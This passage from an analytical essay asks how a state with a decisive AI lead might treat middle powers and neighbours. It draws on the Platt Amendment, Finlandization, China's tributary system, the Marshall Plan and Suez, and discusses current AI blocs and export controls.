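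Cuba's constitutional convention accepted the Platt Amendment by 16 votes to 11, knowing that American troops would otherwise stay. The American military governor, Leonard Wood, wrote privately that the amendment left Cuba "little or no independence".

The broad wording allowed Washington to decide when to intervene. In 1906 a disputed election led to a revolt, the Cuban president resigned with his cabinet, and Americans governed the island until January 1909. American troops returned in 1912 and 1917. The National Archives' *Platt Amendment (1903)* explains that the official aim was to protect Cuba from foreign intervention. But the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The Platt Amendment, 1901* notes that the United States also used its troops to install friendly governments and protect investments. The right to intervene may have encouraged revolts, because a party that lost an election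 could hope that disorder would bring in the Americans to hold another one.

Cuba kept its flag, its courts and, for most of the period, its own elected presidents. It also had easier access to the American sugar market. Ordinary Cubans did not necessarily benefit. *Cuba Under the Platt Amendment* records that cane cutters who had once made a dollar a day were working for 36 cents in the early years of the republic. The Platt Amendment does not fully explain the lower wages, because a destructive war of independence had just ended.

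No rival great power could help Cuba. The main restraints on the United States were its promise not to annex the island, the cost of occupying it, and American voters' limited enthusiasm for doing so. In 1934 Washington gave up the right to intervene but kept the base at Guantánamo Bay, according to American Foreign Relations' *Loans and Debt Resolution*. By then it had less need to send troops. A few months earlier it had helped bring down a Cuban government by refusing to recognise it, while American warships waited offshore.

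### The Pacific states in free association

The Marshall Islands, the Federated States of Micronesia and Palau received more generous terms. The United States administered all three after the Second World War and carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands. The first two entered "free association" with it in 1986, and Palau did in 1994. Under these agreements, the United States controls their defence and can keep other countries' armed forces out. It also tests missiles at Kwajalein, a Marshallese atoll. In return, it gives them money, and their citizens can live and work in the United States without a visa.

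In 2024 Congress approved about $7.1 billion for the three countries over 20 years. Fewer than 200,000 people live there, so this is roughly $2,000 per person a year. No large middle power could expect a similar deal, because the same amount per person would cost about $250 billion a year for a country the size of Japan.

The three states make their own laws and have seats at the United Nations. Palau and the Marshall Islands recognise Taiwan, while Micronesia recognises Beijing. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued the United States for failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament, though American courts dismissed the case.

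But each state gave up control of its security, and the Marshall Islands accepted $150 million as a full settlement of claims from the nuclear tests. A tribunal created under the settlement later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which remains unpaid. The United States has also changed benefits without these countries' consent. In 1996 Congress made most of their migrants ineligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and it did not restore their eligibility until 2020.

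American law and public opinion offer the islands some protection, but rivalry with China probably does more to sustain American funding. Under the previous agreements with Micronesia and the Marshall Islands, trust funds were supposed to replace annual grants after 2023. While Congress delayed the new money, Palau's president warned a senator that China was offering to fill Palau's hotels. Congress approved the money the following month.

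### What an AI leader might demand

A state that wanted to keep its AI lead would have most reason to ask other countries not to build frontier AI. Finland accepted similar restrictions in its 1947 peace treaty, which barred it from having nuclear weapons, guided missiles or submarines and limited its army to 34,400 people. Finland declared the military limits void in 1990, when Soviet power was collapsing. An AI ban could be harder to escape, because a country can recruit soldiers fairly quickly but might never catch up after giving up its AI researchers and large computers for ten years.

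The leader could enforce such a ban by counting the chips it sold to each country. It would have more trouble finding a small team improving an open-weight model, so it might also demand inspections or a say in which companies could hire AI researchers.

Whether a host country can end a foreign base agreement depends heavily on its terms. Moscow's lease on Porkkala had an end date, which gave Finland something to negotiate over. The American lease on Guantánamo ends only if both governments agree or the Americans leave, and Cuba has been unable to end it for more than 60 years. If the leading state wanted its own guards at a data centre, the host country would be wise to insist on an end date.

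A leading state can demand changes to another country's regulations without a treaty. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada abandoned the tax two days later. A leading state could similarly ask for weaker privacy rules or for access to health records to train its models. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can already demand data that American companies store abroad.

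### Whether AI would make control cheaper

Surveillance used to require a lot of people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 employees and perhaps 180,000 informants, together about one for every 60 East Germans. An AI system could do much of this work for far less money. If each person in a country of five million produced 10,000 words a day in messages and recorded calls, the total would be about 65 billion tokens a day. At $1 per million tokens, a leader could have AI read all of it for $65,000 a day, or about $24 million a year, which is less than the price of one modern fighter jet.

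With AI surveillance, the leading state could identify which officials in a weaker country were only pretending to cooperate, and which voters might support a less friendly party. The Soviet Union had nothing like this in Finland. It relied on contacts with politicians, journalists and business leaders, and had much less influence on ordinary Finns, who put up with official talk of eternal friendship and mostly ignored it.

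The leader would first need to get the data. A country that encrypted its communications and ran its own servers would be much harder to watch than one that used the leader's cloud companies for everything. Information alone wouldn't produce obedience, but a leader that controlled access to AI could punish a particular ministry or company without invading. Finland's experience suggests people may censor themselves even under very little surveillance if their careers depend on it.

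The leading state might win the collaboration of local politicians as easily as the Soviet Union did in Finland. A politician could follow Kekkonen's example by claiming to be the only one the leading state would trust with its best models. The harm might also take decades to appear. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* argues that Finns resisted the worst of Finlandization for decades, until a generation with no memory of the war grew up. A country that understood the risks when it signed an AI agreement could have the same trouble 30 years later.

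### Whether the old restraints would survive

Around 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in the Winter War, against about 26,000 Finns. A state with a decisive AI advantage could send drones and robots instead of soldiers, and use AI to help run the occupation. Heavy casualties would then no longer deter it, although Britain and France might still have nuclear weapons that could. A war could also destroy the factories the state wanted, so it would probably prefer threats to invasion.

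The second restraint, a rival bloc, would disappear. But rivalry also caused much of the pressure on Finland, since both of its crises arose from fears about Germany and Berlin. An unrivalled leader would have less reason to care about a small country's alliances. The United States gave up its right to intervene in Cuba when no European power threatened its position there. That is mildly encouraging, but Washington could give up the right because it had other ways to get what it wanted.

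The main remaining restraints on the leader would be its own laws, elections and conscience. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that once superintelligence exists, the winner will no longer have an incentive to share power. That claim is too strong if the winner's voters dislike ruling foreigners, as many Americans disliked ruling Cuba. But American voters also tolerated the Platt Amendment for more than 30 years.

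### Whether Europe is already a vassal

A vassal was originally a medieval lord who owed loyalty and military service to a greater one. *The Art of Vassalisation*, a 2023 paper by Jeremy Shapiro and Jana Puglierin for the European Council on Foreign Relations, argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made Europeans more dependent on American protection, after 15 years in which the American economy had grown much faster than theirs. When the EU accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its exports in July 2025, the French prime minister, François Bayrou, called it submission. Caffarra's attack on "middle power leverage" makes the same charge against those who want Europe to bargain for American AI.

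President Macron said in April 2023 that being an ally did not mean being a vassal, though he had warned days earlier that Europe could become one. The work of the legal scholar Anu Bradford gives a reason to doubt the label. She has argued since 2012 that the EU often sets rules for the whole world, because foreign companies find it easier to follow its standards everywhere than to make separate products for Europe. The EU regulates even the largest American companies, and few vassals have had that kind of power over the companies of the state they depended on.

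Lake's theory supports neither side completely. He describes postwar Western Europe as a hierarchy, with American bases and an American general always in command of NATO's forces, but says Europeans accepted it in exchange for protection. They could also withdraw some of that consent. In 1966 President de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and told American forces to leave, which they did in about a year. By contrast, when Hungary tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, the Soviet Union sent in tanks.

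Ending the dependence would be harder today if it were on AI. American companies have about 70 per cent of the European cloud market, according to a 2025 estimate by Synergy Research Group. A government that gave those companies a year to leave would first have to find other servers for its hospitals and tax records.

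## Asian neighbours under a Chinese-led AI order

European governments worry about becoming vassals of the United States, but Asian governments also have to consider a Chinese lead. The usual precedent for a Chinese-led order is the tributary system, in which neighbouring rulers acknowledged the Chinese emperor as their superior and mostly governed as they liked. It was at its height under the Ming and Qing dynasties, from 1368 until the nineteenth century. Historians disagree about how gentle it was and whether it was a system at all.

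### Tribute, investiture and trade

Tributary rulers sent envoys to the Chinese capital at set intervals, which under the Qing were every year for Korea and every ten years for Burma. The envoys presented local products and kowtowed, touching their foreheads to the ground nine times. The emperor gave presents in return, often worth more than the tribute, and merchants travelling with the envoys could trade under official supervision. When a new king took the throne, the emperor sent him a patent of appointment and a seal, a procedure called investiture. An invested king could ask for help against attackers, and in the 1590s the Ming sent armies to help Korea repel a Japanese invasion.

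China controlled the ritual, the ranking of states and much of the legal access to its market, but it did not usually choose a neighbour's king, collect his taxes or write his laws. In 1789 a Vietnamese leader, Nguyen Hue, routed a Qing army that had come to restore the previous dynasty, yet the Qing emperor soon invested him as king.

The island kingdom of Ryukyu, now Okinawa, had two overlords. The Japanese domain of Satsuma conquered it in 1609 but let it keep sending tribute to China because the trade was profitable. Satsuma's officials kept out of sight whenever Chinese envoys visited. The arrangement lasted more than 250 years, and the Qing court either did not notice Satsuma's control or chose to ignore it.

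### Whether the system kept the peace

The American historian John King Fairbank gave the model its standard form in *The Chinese World Order* (1968). He described China's foreign relations as an extension of the Confucian hierarchy at home, with China at the centre and other peoples ranked by their cultural and geographic closeness to it. Foreign rulers tolerated the ritual largely to get trade, which emperors allowed because the ritual brought them prestige.

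In *East Asia Before the West* (2010), the political scientist David Kang argues that a hierarchy led by China kept East Asia fairly peaceful. He counts only two large wars between China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan from 1368 to 1841: the Ming invasion of Vietnam and the Japanese invasion of Korea. European states fought each other far more often. In Kang's view, the smaller Asian states shared China's script and Confucian learning and accepted its higher rank as legitimate, and China had little wish to conquer neighbours that accepted its rank.

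The count depends heavily on which neighbours it includes. In the 1750s the Qing destroyed the Zunghars, a Mongol people in Central Asia, most of whom died of smallpox or were killed by Qing troops. The Qing then invaded Burma four times in the 1760s. Peter Perdue, the historian of the Zunghar conquest, has argued that the "tributary system" is largely a modern invention that lumps together relationships emperors handled case by case, often by force. The political scientist Yuan-kang Wang found that the Ming tended to attack when they were strong and accommodate when they were weak. Even Korea, the model tributary, submitted to the Qing only after two invasions, and its king had to give up his sons as hostages.

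Kang discusses the frontier wars, but he treats China's relations with nomads as different from its relations with Confucian states. That may be historically right, but it is less reassuring about the future, since a neighbour can't know in advance which group a dominant China would put it in. The old system was also loose partly because China lacked the means to control its neighbours more closely. A court that heard from Burma once in ten years could hardly govern it, whereas AI could make close supervision easy.

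Yuen Foong Khong, a political scientist in Singapore, argued in *The American Tributary System* (2013) that the United States has the most successful tributary system of all. It offers other states protection and access to its market, and in return it wants them to recognise its leadership and copy its political institutions. If he is right, a Chinese lead would move Japan and South Korea from one hierarchy to another. They would still have reason to prefer the American one, because a democracy gives up more by deferring to a one-party state than to another democracy.

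### What China offers now

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China's counterpart to Pax Silica. The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

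*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that promotes cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The announcement mentions no power to bind members, no budget and no right to use Chinese models. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO a way of pushing developing countries towards Chinese technology. She says that China's earlier attempts to found such bodies have not been particularly successful, but that this offer is more attractive than most.

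The day after the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). That averages about seven places a year for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries. He also promised AI centres with six regional groups, including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

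China has given grants or loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to AidData figures cited by Business Standard, though most of the top recipients are in Africa. Debt can turn into control of infrastructure, as in Laos, which owes about half of its external public debt to China. In 2021, Laos gave a company with a Chinese majority owner a 25-year concession to run its high-voltage grid.

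Most foreigners, however, use Chinese AI through open-weight models, which come with no political conditions. Schaefer sees these models as a rare opportunity for China to make the world dependent on its technology, since the United States offers few cheap, open alternatives.

### China's promises to share AI

For years, Chinese leaders have promised openness in AI. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) calls AI an "international public good". At the conference where the plan was released, Premier Li Qiang said China was willing to share its advances, particularly with developing countries (Dawn, *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*). Xi again encouraged "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" in a 2026 speech. In November, he called for an open ecosystem for innovation in the Asia-Pacific (*Remarks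 by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). China's ambassador in Washington even invited the United States to join WAICO (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*).

The best evidence for these promises is that Chinese companies have published many of their strongest models. But in July 2026 officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control catalogue. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that recent additions to the catalogue had mostly been methods for processing rare earths and making magnets and batteries, areas where other countries already depend on China.

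According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would require a licence to export a model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or ranks in the top ten on a leaderboard. It would ban exports of AI with strong hacking abilities unless the technology was already public. China's partners could therefore lack the best tools for defending their networks, as America's allies did in June.

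China's draft AI export controls exempt websites and apps, so foreigners could still use Chinese models through them, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). But putting a covered model on foreign servers would count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The exemption thus favours the kind of access that Beijing can later cut off.

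The Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The rules may add little more than paperwork, at least at first. But China's current openness is weak evidence of what it would do with a decisive lead. Companies that are behind have a strong reason to give models away, because doing so wins users who would otherwise pay American companies. They would lose that reason if they pulled ahead.

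### How China has used economic pressure

In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system. China complained that the system's radar could see into Chinese territory. It never announced sanctions, but inspectors closed most of the Chinese supermarkets belonging to Lotte, the company that had provided land for the system. They usually cited fire safety. Chinese travel agencies also stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and Chinese visitors fell from 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017. The Hyundai Research Institute estimated that the dispute would cost South Korea 8.5 trillion won in 2017, about 0.5 per cent of GDP, and China 1.1 trillion won, about 0.01 per cent.

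That October, Seoul said it would not add THAAD batteries, join the American missile-defence network, or form a military alliance with the United States and Japan. It kept the battery it already had. Exports to China still rose by about 14 per cent that year, largely because Chinese factories needed South Korean memory chips.

Chinese trade restrictions did limited damage to Australia's exports overall. After Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in April 2020, China imposed tariffs of about 80 per cent on its barley and up to 218 per cent on its wine, and blocked much of its coal. In September 2021 the Australian treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, said that sales of the targeted goods to China had fallen by A$5.4 billion over a year, while sales of the same goods to other countries had risen by A$4.4 billion. Winemakers found it harder to replace their Chinese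 customers. China spared iron ore, which its steel mills needed, and had lifted nearly all the restrictions by the end of 2024, though Australia had not withdrawn its call for an inquiry.

In both disputes China mainly restricted imports, but if it led in AI it could withhold exports. Japan's experience with rare earths is a closer comparison. In September 2010, after Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain, Japanese importers reported that shipments of rare earths from China had stopped. Beijing denied imposing an embargo, and some scholars doubt that there was one. Japan released the captain within weeks and helped finance an Australian producer, Lynas. A decade later it still bought about 60 per cent of its rare earths from China, down from around 90. If China cut off its AI, a country could switch to an American model much faster than Japan could switch rare earth suppliers, provided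 the United States still sold one that was good enough.

### Japan and South Korea

China would want different things from Japan and South Korea than the United States does. Washington asks them not to sell advanced chip equipment and memory to China, so Beijing might first demand those sales. Its security demands would probably resemble the assurances Seoul gave it in 2017 and include limits on missile defences and American bases. Such demands would fit Lake's description of a sphere of influence.

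South Korea is more exposed to Chinese pressure than Japan because it borders North Korea, whose main trading partner is China, and because Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory chip factories in China. China has also put pressure on Japan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, and China responded by advising its citizens not to visit.

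If American forces stayed, both countries might be able to refuse the security demands even with China ahead in AI, as long as American nuclear weapons still deterred Beijing. If the forces left, both would have to accommodate China or build their own nuclear weapons. About three-quarters of South Koreans already favour building them, according to polls by the Asan Institute in Seoul. American troops would do less to prevent economic pressure. They were in South Korea throughout the dispute over THAAD, an American missile defence system, and Lotte still lost its Chinese supermarkets.

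### Southeast Asia

Seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed the WAICO agreement. The Philippines has joined Pax Silica instead, and Singapore is still undecided about WAICO. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament that ASEAN has no common position on WAICO or Pax Silica, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026). The same article cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese officials offered "exclusive privileges" to ASEAN countries that backed their plans.

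Many in the region would like to avoid choosing between China and the United States. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said her country should be able to belong to both groups and "choose the best system", Business Standard reported. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore surveys officials, academics and business people across Southeast Asia each year. When it asked which power ASEAN should side with if forced to choose, 50.5 per cent picked China in 2024, but 52.3 per cent picked the United States in 2025. Answers differed sharply by country. In 2024, three-quarters of Malaysian respondents chose China, while 83 per cent of Filipino respondents chose the United States.

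Laos and Cambodia already defer to China on many issues and might find a Chinese-led order much like the present, with cheaper AI. Vietnam and the Philippines have more to lose because they dispute parts of the South China Sea with China, and deferring to China would not settle who owns the fish and gas there. If the United States withdrew from the region, both would lose a counterweight to China, and the Philippines would also lose the protection promised by its American defence treaty, which Vietnam does not have.

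Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that "technological swing states" such as Singapore, India and South Korea could gain influence by certifying and auditing the superpowers' AI, if both superpowers trust them. Neither superpower can easily check what the other's AI does. This role depends on there being two powers to mediate between. A China with a decisive lead might find Singapore's certificates useful for reassuring customers, but it would no longer need them for agreements with Washington.

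### Taiwan

The tributary system offers Taiwan no precedent for keeping its autonomy, because the Qing governed the island as their own territory from 1684 to 1895. Beijing still claims Taiwan and has long proposed "one country, two systems", the formula under which it promised Hong Kong 50 years of autonomy in 1997. In 2020 it imposed a security law that ended most organised opposition in Hong Kong. Fewer than one in ten Taiwanese want unification, now or later, according to long-running polls by National Chengchi University in Taipei.

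Taiwan is developing a language model based on its own government data, traditional Chinese characters and the languages of its ethnic minorities, to reduce its dependence on Chinese models. Johanna Costigan writes in DigiChina that it is hard to imagine Beijing supporting that effort, despite Xi's promise that AI should respect other cultures. The model would not protect Taiwan from a blockade, to which the island is vulnerable because it imports more than 90 per cent of its energy and usually keeps less than two weeks' supply of natural gas.

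Taiwan's future depends on the United States more than any other place's in the region does. A blockade might fail if the United States were willing to send ships and aircraft to break it. Without American help, Taiwan would have to hope that China was afraid of wrecking the world's most important chip factories. That fear could fade if China no longer needed the chips. If it still needed them, it might be unable to run the captured factories without foreign parts and engineers for their Dutch machines.

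## The Marshall Plan and postwar American power as a precedent

Whether Taiwan and its neighbours should trust an American lead in AI more than a Chinese one depends partly on how the United States has used great power before. In 1945 it made about half of the world's manufactured goods, and until 1949 it was the only country with an atomic bomb. It paid for part of Western Europe's recovery through the European Recovery Program, or Marshall Plan, which Secretary of State George Marshall proposed in June 1947. But it also lent Britain money in 1946 on terms that soon caused a financial crisis, and in 1956 it used Britain's shortage of dollars to force it to end its invasion of Egypt.

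### What the United States gave

Between April 1948 and June 1952, sixteen countries received about $13.3 billion, or $143 billion in 2017 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018). More than 90 per cent of it was grants. Crafts (2011), in *The Marshall Plan*, puts the annual cost at a little over 1 per cent of American national income. The recipients gained about 2 per cent of GDP a year on average, though the share varied widely:

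| Recipient | Aid, 1948–1951 ($ billion) | Aid per year as share of GDP |
|---|---:|---:|
| United Kingdom | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| France | 2.4 | 2.2% |
| Italy | 1.3 | 2.3% |
| West Germany | 1.3 | 1.5% |
| Netherlands | 0.9 | 4.0% |
| Austria | 0.6 | 5.7% |
| Sweden | 0.1 | 0.4% |

Most of the aid arrived as goods. If a French mill needed American cotton, the United States paid the American seller in dollars and the mill paid in francs. The francs went into a "counterpart fund", which the French government could spend on projects such as power stations if American officials approved. Britain used 97 per cent of its own fund to reduce its national debt.

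Each country also signed a treaty promising to stabilise its currency and lower its trade barriers, including those against West Germany. In April 1950 American officials withheld aid from Greece to force changes in its domestic policy, and they threatened to do the same to Italy. But they could not push the French and Italian governments very far, because the likely alternative was a government that included communists. The Americans made no serious attempt to stop Britain from nationalising its industries.

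### Whether the money or the conditions mattered

The historian Alan Milward argued in 1984 that the Marshall Plan was too small to explain Europe's recovery. A rough calculation supports him. If a country invested all its aid, investment would rise by 2 per cent of GDP. Its capital stock was worth about two years' output, so the stock would grow about 1 percentage point faster. As a usual rule, each extra point of capital growth adds about a third of a point to output growth, so output would grow about 0.35 points faster a year. Crafts reports a statistical estimate of 0.3 points. Over four years, either figure adds up to a little more than 1 per cent of output, while the recipients' total output rose by about a third.

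J. Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen replied in 1993 that the conditions attached to Marshall aid, and the policies those conditions encouraged, mattered more than the capital. Governments had to end inflation by cutting spending or raising taxes, and every group wanted another to bear the cost. Aid reduced the cost and made compromise easier. De Long and Eichengreen also thought aid helped workers and employers reach a bargain in which workers accepted modest pay rises and employers invested the profits.

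The effect on trade is the easiest to trace. European currencies were not freely convertible, so France could not use what it earned in Italy to pay for Belgian coal, and trade between any two countries had to balance. In 1950 the recipients of Marshall aid set up the European Payments Union, which let each country settle a single balance with all the others. The United States supplied $350 million to start it. By 1958 trade within Europe was 2.3 times its 1950 level. Crafts cites an estimate that economic integration had raised European incomes by nearly 20 per cent by the mid-1970s, many times the direct effect of the aid.

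But Europe might have freed its trade without American help. Spain, which was left out of the plan, did so in 1959 and also grew quickly. Milward doubted that Washington controlled the outcome, since the payments union fell well short of the customs union Washington had wanted. The economist Charles Kindleberger, quoted in the Marshall Foundation's *Analyzing the Marshall Plan* (2014), considered the plan "necessary" but not sufficient. The historian Niall Ferguson, quoted in The American Interest (2018), speculated that Western Europe could have managed without it. The evidence supports little more than Crafts's conclusion that the direct effects were modest and the indirect ones possibly larger.

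If De Long and Eichengreen are right, a middle power offered AI aid should study the conditions more closely than the amount. Conditions can serve the recipients as well as the giver. Ritschl's *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951* describes research that treats the plan as a way to commit European countries to cooperation. Germany's neighbours wanted reparations and feared a strong Germany, but they also needed German coal, steel and machinery. Washington tied aid to an agreement on rebuilding West Germany, and kept troops in Europe to make that agreement safer.

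### Why Washington paid

Fear of the Soviet Union was the main reason the United States funded the Marshall Plan. Communist parties were already large in France and Italy, and many American officials thought hunger and unemployment would bring them to power. In February 1948 communists seized control of Czechoslovakia. Within weeks the Senate passed the plan by 69 votes to 17 and the House by 329 to 74. Crafts considers it inconceivable that Congress would have supported another large aid programme without the Cold War. When the Korean War began in 1950, the United States shifted its aid from European recovery to rearmament.

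American companies also wanted customers. In 1946 and 1947 Europe imported about $9 billion a year more than its exports could pay for, and the United States had a surplus of similar size. Some older histories therefore describe the plan as an export subsidy for big business. AFSA's *Helping Europe Help Itself* calls it an oversimplification to say that the plan mainly served a few industrialists, since diplomats favoured it too. The aid also helped to build European steel mills that would compete with American ones.

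American farmers, exporters and unions all stood to gain from the Marshall Plan. The law encouraged purchases of surplus American crops, required a quarter of the wheat to be shipped as flour, and reserved half of all cargo for American ships. Europeans spent about 70 per cent of the aid dollars in the United States. The Truman administration also sent cabinet members around the country to give speeches. By December 1947, only 17 per cent of Americans who had heard of the plan opposed it.

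### A leader that limits itself

The American political scientist G. John Ikenberry gave the best-known explanation of this restraint in *After Victory* (2001). He argued that a state that wins a great war can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or join them in institutions whose rules limit its own freedom of action. Weaker states fear domination and abandonment, but shared institutions give them less reason to resist, so the leader spends less on forcing them to obey. In Ikenberry's view, the United States limited itself in this way through NATO, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and common trade rules. Its open political system helped, because allies could see decisions coming and lobby against them.

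In Ikenberry's account, a leading state also binds itself because it expects to become weaker. Institutions are hard to change once states have built their policies around them, so an order the leader likes can outlast its power. By 1950 it was reasonable to expect Europe and Japan to catch up with the United States. A state with a decisive AI advantage would expect to stay ahead, so it would have less reason to bind itself.

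In a 1986 article, the Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad called American influence in postwar Western Europe an "empire by invitation". The British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, worked hard to bring the United States into a military alliance, and many European governments feared American withdrawal more than American control. In 1947 the sixteen countries met in Paris and initially asked for $19 billion in aid. Czechoslovakia had wanted to attend, but Stalin made it refuse.

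Lundestad accepted that the United States also had strong reasons of its own for getting involved in Europe. The European governments that invited it were afraid of the Soviet Union. If a decisive AI lead removed the threat from a rival, allies would have less reason to invite the leader in, and their invitation might no longer matter.

### The 1946 loan and the Suez crisis

In August 1945, days after Japan agreed to surrender, President Truman ended Lend-Lease, the programme that had supplied Britain during the war. The economist John Maynard Keynes went to Washington hoping for a gift, or at least an interest-free loan. He came back with a loan of $3.75 billion at 2 per cent interest, which Britain finished repaying in 2006. The rate was low by commercial standards, but as a condition Britain had to let foreigners exchange the pounds they earned from trade for dollars within a year of the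 loan taking effect.

Britain met the deadline on 15 July 1947. Holders of pounds rushed to buy dollars, and the government had to suspend the exchange on 20 August, by which time most of the loan was gone. Congress had also ended wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946. Yet less than two years after the loan took effect, the United States was giving Britain grants. Britain was still short of dollars, but Washington had become much more worried about the Soviet Union. This comparison is probably the best evidence that rivalry, more than friendship, explains the Marshall Plan.

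In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal. Britain and France, under a secret agreement with Israel, attacked Egypt that autumn. President Eisenhower opposed the invasion, as did most members of the United Nations. Investors sold pounds, and Britain's reserves of gold and dollars fell by $279 million in November, to less than $2 billion. Britain needed a loan from the IMF, but the United States would not support one while British troops remained in Egypt, and it also held back emergency oil supplies. Britain announced its withdrawal on 3 December, and a week later the IMF agreed to provide up to $1.3 billion.

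According to Ikenberry, the IMF was one of the institutions that made American power acceptable. During the Suez crisis, the United States also used it to put pressure on Britain, which could not get IMF money over American objections. The political scientist Randall Schweller has criticised Ikenberry along these lines, arguing that rivalry with the Soviet Union held the Western order together and that its institutions did little to restrain the United States. An international body that rations frontier AI could also both make the leading state's power acceptable and give it a means of pressure, depending on the body's voting rules.

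France was in less trouble because it had arranged its own IMF credit in October, before the attack. Afterwards, Britain repaired its relations with Washington, while France kept developing its own nuclear bomb, which it tested in 1960. Keeping open models ready would be a similar precaution for a country that depends on American AI.

### Whether the same reasons would apply to AI

A leading state with a serious rival could have as much reason to help its allies as the United States had in 1948. The best time for a middle power to receive AI aid may therefore be before the lead becomes decisive, although that is also when the leader has the fewest resources to spare.

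The leader would also need foreign demand less than the United States did in 1947, when American factories could make more than Americans were buying and Europe was the obvious customer. An economy run by AI and robots could use its surplus to build more data centres and power stations. It would have even less need for foreign workers, whereas Washington in the 1940s wanted Germans back at work so that it could stop shipping coal and machinery to Europe. The leader would still need foreign raw materials. The Marshall Plan set aside 5 per cent of the counterpart funds for administrative costs and for materials the United States needed, and paid for projects such as nickel mines in New Caledonia and bauxite mines in Jamaica. An AI leader might well secure materials in the same way.

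A domestic coalition would be harder to build now. Cloud companies might lobby for a programme that paid foreigners to use their models, as farmers did for one that bought their wheat. But under the Marshall Plan Congress encouraged the export of surplus goods and discouraged the export of scarce ones, and computing power has been scarce. American workers who had lost their jobs to AI would also want the money spent at home. The Marshall Plan took about 13 per cent of the federal budget in its first year. By 2016 foreign aid had fallen to 0.8 per cent, and in 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the main aid agency.

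Through the Marshall Plan, the United States gained trading partners and military allies who could help defend themselves. It was willing to make them more productive, and by the end of 1951 it had paid for more than 6,000 Europeans to come and study American methods. A state trying to keep an AI lead would rather give away medicines, software or money than the ability to build frontier models.

Marshall aid was also temporary. Funding fell from $6.2 billion in the first period to $2.3 billion in the third, because Europe had skilled workers and mainly lacked capital and dollars. If AI had made those workers uncompetitive, a few years of aid would not have made them self-supporting again, and the payments might have had to continue indefinitely, even though Congress authorised the money only one year at a time.

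### One per cent of a much larger economy

The United States produces about $30 trillion a year. If its output grew tenfold, 1 per cent would be $3 trillion a year, or nearly $400 for each of the 7.9 billion people outside the United States. Tenfold growth would take 67 years at 3.5 per cent a year, the rate economists forecast if AI advances very rapidly, and about 16 years at 15 per cent.

Such a payment would add more than 10 per cent to today's average income in India, but only about 1 per cent in Japan. If output in the rest of the world stayed at about $90 trillion, average income in the United States would rise from about 8 times the average elsewhere to 77 times. The payment would reduce that ratio to 74. It would be almost as large a share of the leader's income as the Marshall Plan was, and it could end much extreme poverty, but it would hardly change the balance of power.

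The leader might not divide the money equally either. Britain and France received 44 per cent of Marshall aid, and Ritschl reports criticism that the aid often followed political needs more than economic ones. If an AI leader gave the whole $3 trillion to a billion people in allied countries, they would get $3,000 each a year and people elsewhere would get nothing.

Neither the United States nor China has offered anything close to a Marshall Plan for AI. Xi's training places and regional centres are technical assistance, a category that received less than half of 1 per cent of Marshall aid. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created in July 2025, promotes packages of American chips, models and services to foreign buyers, and the US government can help finance them with loans and guarantees. For the buyer, this is closer to the American loan to Britain in 1946 than to the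 Marshall grants of 1948, because the buyer must repay what it borrows.

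## Whether promises to share the gains can be believed

The United States or China might promise other countries a large share of the gains from AI while it still needed their help. But it would have to keep that promise later, when it might no longer need anyone. This is a commitment problem, because the leading state would then have both the power and a reason to break its word.

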